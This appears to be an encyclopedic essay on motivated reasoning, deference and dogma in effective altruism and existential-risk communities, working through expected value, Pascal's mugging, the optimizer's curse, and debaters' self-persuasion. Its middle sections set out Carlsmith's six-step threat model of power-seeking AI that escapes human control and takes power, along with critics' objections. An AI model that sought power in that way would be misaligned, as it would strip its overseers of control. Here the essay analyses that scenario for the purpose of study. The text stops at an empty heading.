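# Motivated reasoning and dogma in movements built around low-probability, high-stakes causes

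## The movements and the worry about them

Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the field of existential risk are overlapping movements that took shape in Britain and the United States in the 2000s. Many of their members work to prevent catastrophes that have never happened and may never happen, such as an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. If one did happen, the loss would be immense, so nobody can wait for the event to find out who was right. Both critics and members have asked how well people can judge such a cause once they have built careers and friendships around it.

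### Three communities and their overlap

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It is usually dated to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Two former hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in the United States in 2007. The name "effective altruism" came from a 2011 vote on what to call an umbrella organisation.

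The early members took from the philosopher Peter Singer the argument that distance makes no moral difference, so a child dying of malaria on another continent has the same claim to help as a child drowning in front of us. That led them to global health. Many then reasoned that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space, and that most of the people who will ever live are not yet born. This view, longtermism, makes the survival of humanity an obvious priority. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) describe how members then chose among the threats by asking how important, neglected and tractable each was. AI came out near the top because hardly anyone was working on it, so extra effort would go further there, though members did not necessarily think it the most likely disaster.

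The rationalist community grew around essays on how to think clearly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. He and the economist Robin Hanson began the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and the forum LessWrong split off from it in 2009. The essays, known as the Sequences, teach people to watch for their own biases and to hold beliefs as probabilities that change with the evidence. Concern about AI preceded the community, since Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000.

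Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would therefore count, even if some people survived. Bostrom's institute closed in 2024, but others had followed it, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012).

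These communities are less separate in practice than on paper. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre and gives to effective altruist causes. Beard and Torres, whose history runs to 2020, thought that a large share of existential-risk scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Some insiders dislike the result. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that a single "techno-utopian" approach, which few outsiders share, dominates the field.

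Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports on a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists. Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. Support for AI work has risen steadily since the survey first asked about it, and it is stronger among highly engaged members than among less engaged ones. Funding leans more toward global health, which receives about half of the money according to a rough estimate in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Global catastrophic risks of all kinds receive about 30%, up from about 20% in 2024.

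Funders who specialise in catastrophe divide their money very differently. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, AI projects received 86% of the roughly $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the movement's largest funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, increased its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, out of a total above $1 billion. On LessWrong, posts about AI multiplied from April 2022 while posts about rationality held steady. So the claim that effective altruism is "really" about AI is wrong about most of the money, though closer to the truth about the movement's most committed members.

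### Earlier movements that warned of catastrophe

People organised to prevent global catastrophe long before anyone worried much about AI. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins the modern story with scientists from the Manhattan Project, who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later they put a "Doomsday Clock" on its cover, where midnight represents global destruction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell helped to start the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. When he thought the press was getting used to the campaign, he helped to start a second group for civil disobedience, which newspapers would be sure to report.

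Environmental warnings followed. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich, predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and economists, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to argue that growth would hit its limits within a century. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and Sagan presented the idea in a popular Sunday magazine before the scientific paper was published.

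Some of these warnings proved more accurate than others. Famine on the scale the Ehrlichs described did not occur. The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues wrote in 1981 that warming from carbon dioxide should stand out from natural variation by the end of the century, and it did. At the time, an outsider would have had trouble telling which warning would prove accurate from its tone or its supporters' devotion.

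Other cases may never be settled. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, which could mean that the campaigners exaggerated the risk, that they helped to prevent a war, or that everyone was lucky. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that put the probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, but add that we may never know the true probability.

### Expected value

The reasoning that sends people towards such causes rests on expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a government can prevent one of two losses but not both. If it ignores the first, 1,000 people will certainly die. If it ignores the second, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll of the second is

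8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths,

which is eight times the toll of the first. A government that goes by expected value will therefore deal with the remote disaster and let the 1,000 die. It will almost certainly have nothing to show for the choice.

Longtermists also count future people, which makes the numbers far larger than any in ordinary experience. Bostrom supposed that the future might hold 10^54 years of life, gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and considered a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He wrote that even this cut would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10^20 lives. If each life lasts a hundred years, the multiplication gives about 10^30 lives. Bostrom's figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion, though correcting it does not change what he recommends.

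Philosophers illustrate the discomfort this causes with a thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to create a vast amount of suffering unless he gets what he demands. He is almost certainly lying, but if he threatens enough suffering, the tiny chance that he is telling the truth outweighs the harm of giving in. Beard and Torres note that one can take results like these as a reason to reject the method rather than to fund the cause.

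Defenders reply that the case does not depend on any single extreme number. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that many effective altruists back work on existential risk because they believe almost any reasonable set of values makes it worthwhile. This is a better argument than the multiplication alone, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and people who talk mostly to each other can come to share a narrow idea of which numbers are reasonable.

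### Is the probability low?

Many members would reject the phrase "low-probability", at least for AI. The rationalist writer Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, says that many in the community expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board, very soon, and that many of those expect it to cause human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that extinction was the default result of further AI development. Many AI experts outside the movement also give catastrophe a non-negligible chance. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that President Trump called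 the idea a hoax that same month. The poll is not evidence about the risk itself, but it does show that the belief is no longer fringe.

The label "low-probability" matters because it determines which objection applies. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% can take it seriously without multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks. The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to that person, and critics should instead ask where the 10% came from.

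Even when a disaster is fairly likely, the chance that one person's work or donation prevents it can be tiny. If a grant lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9999999%, it saves eight lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. No observation could distinguish that grant from one that did nothing. "Low-probability" may therefore be a fair description of the difference any single supporter makes, even if it describes the catastrophe poorly.

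### One person's error and a group's

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning guided by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, not only by the wish to be accurate. *Deference* is adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without judging the reasons for it. A *dogma* is a belief that a group shields from evidence and penalises members for questioning.

Motivated reasoning is an individual's error, which colleagues can sometimes correct. A researcher whose salary depends on concern about a danger may read an ambiguous result as alarming, and the mistake can end there if a colleague checks the work and objects. It persists if the colleagues took their own estimates from the researcher, if the people who would have objected have left, or if objecting might lose someone a grant. None of the colleagues has to reason badly for this to happen. Each may be sensibly deferring to someone who seems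 to know more, as patients do with doctors, but the group has still lost its means of finding out that it is wrong.

Under this definition, a dogma can be true, because a belief is a dogma if the group treats it as one. Evidence that a movement punishes doubters is therefore evidence about the movement, not about whether the catastrophe is coming.

### The worry, and what members say to it

The strongest form of the worry is that these movements would keep their beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. Members cannot test their beliefs against the predicted disaster, because it has not happened yet and might leave nobody to learn from it. The stakes are so high that any doubt about the details seems minor. Belief also brings members work, friends and a sense of importance, all of which they may lose if they stop believing.

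Mainstream expert opinion is also a weak check on these movements. Ballan reports that the survey respondents who favoured deferring to mainstream experts tended to give AI a lower priority. But people who distrust experts do not necessarily think for themselves. Brennan, who interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the community's edge, quotes the AI researcher Jessica Taylor on rationalists: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Brennan writes that the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will bring readers into a small elite shaping humanity's future, and that some newcomers arrive wanting an authority to remake them and give them a part in the plan. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that people in the field have held back criticism for fear that funding would go elsewhere.

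Members answer that few movements invite criticism as much as theirs do. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists "open truthseeking" among its principles, and the Sequences are largely about noticing one's own mistakes. Chappell says that the cause areas are only current best guesses and that nobody should blindly defer to actual effective altruists. Despite the criticism, Brennan finds the wider rationalist community "remarkably functional". Brennan also says that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and that effective altruists have widely criticised their own habit of deference. Believing that the stakes are high does not harm everyone, either. One of Brennan's interviewees, Mike Blume, joined when he was depressed and unemployed, and used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He has since become a programmer and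 gives to charity.

This answer has some force, but much of it concerns what members value, while the worry is about what they do. Chappell acknowledges the gap, but sets aside whether effective altruists live up to their principles as a sociological question of limited philosophical interest. Their behaviour is better evidence. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, doubted for years that work on AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote publicly that people who expected rapid progress had predicted much more accurately than he had, and added in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is also how bubbles form. Few heads of large foundations write like that. But Berger was moving towards a view that his colleagues already held and his organisation was already funding, and changing his mind in the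 other direction would have been much harder.

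## Why errors about small probabilities go unnoticed

People who overestimate how much their work reduces the risk of extinction get no result that reveals the error, however large it is. By contrast, a builder who underestimates the load on a beam will see it sag, and an investor who overrates a company will lose money. Even if people working on extinction risk are no more biased than anyone else, their bias does more damage because results don't correct it.

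### A comparison that experience cannot settle

Suppose a donor has $10 million and two ways to spend it. A malaria charity would save 2,000 people at $5,000 per life, which is in the range usually given for the best programmes. A research project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people now alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, four times as many as the charity. But if the true reduction is one in ten million, the project saves only 800 lives in expectation, and the charity saves two and a half times as many. The two options break even at a reduction of one in four million.

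Nobody has any practice in telling such probabilities apart. A grant-maker who approves one project like this every week for forty years approves about 2,000. If each project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, the chance that any of them prevents it is about 0.2%; if each cuts it by one in ten million, the chance is about 0.02%. Either way, the grant-maker will almost certainly have prevented nothing. If a project did prevent an extinction, nobody would know, because a world that has escaped extinction looks much like one that was never in danger. Malaria charities make mistakes too, but researchers can hand out bed nets in some villages before others and compare deaths, which can reveal that a charity saved 200 people where it promised 2,000.

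A careful donor might reach an estimate of one in a million by multiplying a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 1% chance that the whole research field averts it, and a 0.2% share of the field's success for this project. None of those three numbers looks outlandish. But if each is twice as high as it should be, their product is eight times too high. The project then saves 1,000 lives in expectation, not 8,000, and the donor should have bought bed nets instead.

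### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Estimates can mislead even when nobody leans towards a favourite. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described an effect that they called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a foundation compares ten projects, each of which would do exactly 100 units of good. Its analysts are honest, but their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 50, so about two-thirds of them fall between 50 and 150. The foundation funds the project with the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks worth

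100 + 1.54 × 50 = 177.

The project the foundation picked is actually worth 100. The analysts' errors cancel out across the ten projects, but the foundation picked the one they overestimated most.

The effect is stronger when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose all ten projects are worth 100, but nine are well understood and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10, while the tenth is speculative and its estimate has a standard deviation of 200. The speculative project will have the highest estimate 47% of the time, compared with 10% if all the estimates were equally rough, and in those cases its estimate will average about 270. Estimates for work on existential risk are much rougher than estimates for bed nets, so a donor who picks the highest estimate will choose existential risk too often, even with no prior preference for it.

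The remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what projects of that kind usually achieve, with larger adjustments for rougher estimates. If the projects' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 50, the winner will appear to be worth about 209 but actually be worth about 154, so the foundation should believe half of the apparent advantage. This correction is difficult to apply to extinction because there is no record of what such projects usually achieve, so its size becomes one more judgement that nobody can check. The curse also does not prove that existential risk is overrated compared with health, since a big enough real advantage will survive the correction.

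### Pascal's mugging

The threatening stranger in Pascal's mugging exploits the same weakness deliberately. If the victim gives the stranger's story a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the stranger needs to threaten only a bit more than a trillion times the harm of handing over a wallet. If the victim lowers the probability to one in a quadrillion, the stranger makes the threat a thousand times larger. This takes no effort and gives the victim no new evidence about whether the stranger can carry it out.

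The victim has ways to refuse the mugger, but each has a drawback. The victim could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But a society that faced a million independent hazards, each with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone, would then ignore all of them, despite a 39% chance that at least one would strike. Or the victim could hold that a threat becomes less believable in proportion to its size. That justifies refusing the mugger, but anyone who applies the rule consistently will also find it nearly impossible to believe that humanity has a vast future, even with good evidence.

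Counting future people brings ordinary donors closer to the victim's position. In one of his more cautious calculations, Bostrom left out space colonisation and digital minds and still valued the future at more than 10^16 lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad criticises this passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*. With 10^16 lives at stake, the donor's research project is a better choice than the malaria charity unless it cuts the risk by less than one in five trillion. A tenfold mistake no longer changes the decision. That is reassuring if the project helps at all, but it also means that hardly any evidence about how well the project works could count against funding it.

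*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to treat warnings of disaster, argues that the mugging doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". It also argues that the danger deserves attention even though nobody can measure it. The engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and since doing nothing is also a choice, people have to rely on rough expert judgement. These arguments support taking the danger seriously, but they don't support the donor's figure of one in a million, which is a claim about what $10 million achieves.

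### When the argument itself may be wrong

Experts sometimes calculate a tiny probability, which looks more solid than a donor's guess. But their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, and read P(X|A) as "the probability of X if A is true". Then

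P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The formula gives

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong.

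The chance that a paper contains a serious mistake is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

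Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that it had a less than two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The calculation took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the safety report's conclusion was right despite the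 flaw in its reasoning.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who had studied the safety of the larger collider, at CERN in Geneva, spoke of odds below 10^-40. The chance that someone made a mistake is so much larger that the figure means little more than that the safety argument leaves no room for a disaster. The collider has since run for years without harm, which is good evidence against a large risk but cannot show whether the risk was one in a million or 10^-40.

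This argument may seem to prove too much, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible way for the pencil to do harm, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That seems right for pencils, but people who disagree about a technology usually disagree about which ways of doing harm are plausible.

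The formula undermines confident alarm as well. Suppose an argument concludes that advanced AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone. If you give the argument a 20% chance of being badly flawed, and think the risk would be 5% if it is, your own estimate should be

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 80%.

The adjusted estimate is still frightening, but it gives a one-in-five chance of survival, compared with one in a hundred under the original argument. Estimates in the middle change less. The adjustment nearly always raises estimates of small risks, because there is more room above one in a billion than below it.

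Estimates of how much good a project does are different, because a project can do harm. Suppose the donor's project has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 10% chance of raising it by one in 100,000, perhaps by speeding up the technology it was meant to make safe. The expected effect is to raise the risk by one in ten million. Donors who consider only how likely a project is to help will miss this.

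### Carlsmith's six steps

Most people who estimate AI risk don't show how they reached their figure. An important exception is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith split the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
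|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
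| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He therefore put the risk at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain and keeps his other figures would also get about 10%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that these numbers are imprecise. With low but tolerable figures for each step he got about 1%, and with high ones about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps is enough to raise the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected" for being worried about it, and that he could not fully correct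 for this.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and publish their own figures. Nate Soares of MIRI put the overall risk above 77%. David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University who had spent three years at an Oxford research institute with ties to effective altruism, put it at 0.00002%. They had read the same report and considered much the same questions, yet their estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million. Writing out the steps did not make the estimates agree, but it does make the disagreement easier to locate. Thorstad gave the third step 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, where Carlsmith had given both 40%, and those two steps account for a factor of 32,000 between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

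*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) raises an objection that bears on those steps. Many people who worry about AI start from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad grants that power is useful. He writes that money is useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about what stands in the way, that they will take it from humanity altogether. He thinks nobody has shown this. The usual examples of AI systems with faulty goals involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

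He is right that "useful" does not imply "pursued at any cost", but some of his evidence is weaker. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, but a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to how a much more capable system would act. And justifying a probability of 0.1% takes reasons to think the claim is false, not just the fact that nobody has proved it.

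### Do long arguments push the answer up or down?

Some critics distrust arguments like Carlsmith's because they are long. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, observe that long abstract arguments are hard to verify and can easily hide errors or motivated reasoning, even if each step looks fine. Small differences in the starting definitions can also lead to very different conclusions. They suggest that it is therefore prudent for outsiders to be more sceptical of longer arguments. This makes sense for someone with no time to check the steps, but it also counts against people who are right about something complicated. Mathematicians trust very long proofs, but they can check each line, whereas the 40% Carlsmith gives for his third step is a judgement.

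Yudkowsky has the opposite worry. In a post written during the 2016 Republican primaries, he described a "Multiple-Stage Fallacy", in which someone lists many things that must all happen, multiplies their probabilities and gets a misleadingly small answer. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the nomination and given Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

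Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes for the low estimates people reach when they multiply the probabilities of many steps. People forget that each success should change their view of the next step. A candidate who has already cleared four hurdles, for example, is evidently stronger than they thought. They also overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps lowers their overall estimate. If an event needs ten things to happen, each 99% certain once the earlier ones have happened, it is 90% likely. But someone reluctant to go above 90% for any single step will put it at 35% at most. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

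Jeff Kaufman, one of the people he criticised, had used the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and that he had looked for other routes and found them much less likely. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he would have loved cryonics to work. Other readers disliked the name because it lets people dismiss any estimate with several steps without finding a mistake in it. One who had competed in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters multiplied steps "all the time".

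Kaufman and his defenders have the stronger argument about the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the mistakes Yudkowsky lists come from choosing the probabilities badly. Yudkowsky's warning is still useful, and it led Carlsmith to try a version with only three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, though he admitted that the test was weak because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that his total leaves out catastrophes that skip one of his steps, and that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong.

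Listing alternative ways an event could happen can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing the steps it requires can shrink it. If a writer names twenty independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and readers hesitate to put any of them below 5%, the combined probability comes to at least 64%. Either presentation can look rigorous, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the writer favored a high or a low estimate.

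### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Even if everyone agreed on the chance of extinction, they would still need to know how much survival is worth. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often get this badly wrong by confusing total risk with risk per period, ignoring other dangers and making unrealistic assumptions about population.

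Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. It will then survive four more centuries on average. A project that removed all of this century's risk, but left later risks alone, would raise that average to five. The gain would be one century at any constant level of risk. To gain an astronomical number of centuries, a project has to reduce the risk in nearly all later centuries as well. For humanity to have even a millionth of one percentage point of chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to average about one in 540,000, so an improvement that sounds tiny can require a very large fall in risk.

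Other dangers limit the gain further. If someone permanently ended the risk from AI, but pandemics and wars still carried a 10% risk of extinction per century, humanity would survive only nine more centuries on average. Many calculations also assume as many future people as the Earth, or the galaxy, can support, although realistic projections show the population falling.

The usual way to defend the large numbers is to suppose that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous time. If the risk is 20% this century but then permanently drops to 0.01% per century, removing this century's risk gains 2,000 centuries on average, instead of the one it would gain if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert on a bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*), he listed it among the speculative ideas that lack the kind of evidence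 he admires in effective altruism's work on global health.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the large numbers, arguing that we should give some real probability to humanity reaching a state of near-zero risk and that even a small probability is enough. The arithmetic supports this. If the safer future just described has a 1% chance of being ours, and the alternative is a constant 20% risk, removing this century's risk gains about 21 centuries on average. If the later risk might fall to one in 100 million per century, the gain is about 200,000 centuries. The blogger also starts from an estimate of 10^52 future people, gives that estimate a 0.01% chance of being right, and finds that cutting the risk by one part in 10^20 would still create 10^28 lives. With numbers this large, the conclusion would hardly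 change even if Thorstad were right that someone had overstated the value of survival a billionfold.

A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that criticises Thorstad, found it "really striking" that he and other academic critics neglect the chance that their own models are wrong. This applies the flawed-argument formula to a sceptic, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who treats one model of the future as certain. But it also allows the reasoning used in Pascal's mugging, because a defender can keep the 1% and imagine a larger future, just as the mugger adds zeros to his threat. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this kind of argument "the nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks that people who give a nontrivial probability to a strong and implausible claim need to argue for it at length.

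People disagree about which claims are implausible. One of Thorstad's critics thinks it reasonable to expect lasting safety if humanity gets through the next few centuries, and considers Thorstad's own assumptions extreme. By contrast, Thorstad reports that leading journals outside the movement most often reject his papers on effective altruism because the editors or referees think the views he criticises are too weak to be worth answering.

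## How people come to believe what suits them

Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to a step in his argument about AI that Thorstad put at 0.1%, and neither had a track record that could force him to revise his estimate. When the evidence allows such different estimates, people's wishes can influence their answers without their noticing.

### From a wish to a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews several decades of experiments on how wishes affect beliefs. Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and accept it only if they find enough support. But their wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind as they look for that support.

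A researcher who has worked on AI safety for five years might come across a paper arguing that the danger is smaller than she thought. She would like her work to matter, so she looks for reasons to doubt the paper. Its experiments used small models, and two of its authors work for an AI company. She then checks the statistics line by line, although last week she read an alarming paper in ten minutes and passed it on to colleagues. She finds a real mistake and concludes that the danger is as great as she had thought. Each of her objections is sound, so she feels that she has been fair. It does not occur to her that she might have found just as many mistakes in the alarming paper if she had checked it as carefully. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls this feeling of fairness an "illusion of objectivity".

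In one set of experiments, Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was an advantage and others to think that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to remember times when they had been introverted and slower to remember times when they had been outgoing. But people changed their view of themselves only as far as their memories allowed, so the extraverts in that group still described themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

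Wanting to be accurate helps people avoid errors, but the timing matters. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements to others, they were less prone to several common errors. Telling people afterwards made no difference. People can also want an accurate answer and a pleasant one at the same time. In a 1976 experiment, people watched three strangers talk, expecting to go on a date with one of them. They paid closer attention to their future date and remembered more about that person, but also liked that person more than the other two. So someone who studies a risk closely can still be biased about it.

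Later research supports some parts of this account better than others. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that people remember welcome information only slightly better than unwelcome information, and that results vary a lot between studies. People generally prefer sources that agree with them, though they sometimes study the other side closely to argue against it. The finding with the clearest evidence is that people judge information more favourably when they like what it implies.

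Hutmacher and colleagues add that motivated reasoning is most common when the evidence is ambiguous, and that everyday life limits it. Someone who wrongly believes that she is a gifted athlete will find out when she tries to compete, but everyday life will not correct someone who wrongly believes that her project is preventing human extinction.

### Fifteen minutes on one side of an argument

Laboratory experiments often use artificial tasks with little at stake, so the effect may not hold outside them. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) looked for it among experienced debaters at four international competitions. The organisers assign each team a side at random and give it 15 minutes to prepare, so debaters know that their assigned side is no evidence of who is right. Because assignment is random, the two sides should also start with the same beliefs on average,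 and a survey at the start of each competition found that they did.

The study covered 19 motions and 473 debaters from 58 countries. One motion was that the European Union's introduction of free movement was regrettable. Just before and just after each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that a relevant factual statement was true. For the free-movement motion, one statement was that in a 2018 survey, more than 35% of Britons said the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms. This measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

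After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' beliefs about the facts had moved 7 percentage points apart. A debater who would otherwise have given a convenient fact a 50% chance of being true gave it about 53% or 54%. The sides also differed by 6 points in their confidence. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The sides hardly differed in what they gave to charity. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in comparable laboratory experiments.

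Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce the debaters' bias toward their own side. They could list more opposing arguments afterwards, but the two sides still differed by 5 points on the facts, and the gap in confidence had not shrunk. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues asked factual questions again on the second day and found that about 80% of the gap remained. They could not follow the debaters any further, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted a month.

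Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the bias. More experienced debaters showed about half the usual bias on factual questions, but were as biased as everyone else in their confidence. The judges, most of them debaters themselves, predicted the bias fairly well when asked. A group can evidently know about a bias and still have it, which is discouraging for communities that hope to reason better by studying their own errors.

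The way the debaters prepared is part of the explanation. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounts for an estimated 44% of the shift in confidence, but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. The debaters had looked for arguments on their own side and did not fully allow for this when judging which side had the better case.

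People who give talks about AI risk or write grant applications also spend years collecting arguments for one side, as do people who handle public relations for AI companies. The experiment cannot show whether the effect grows with practice. Most advocates also choose their side because they already agree with it, so their views have less room to shift, but they have less reason to notice any shift.

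### Are clever people more biased?

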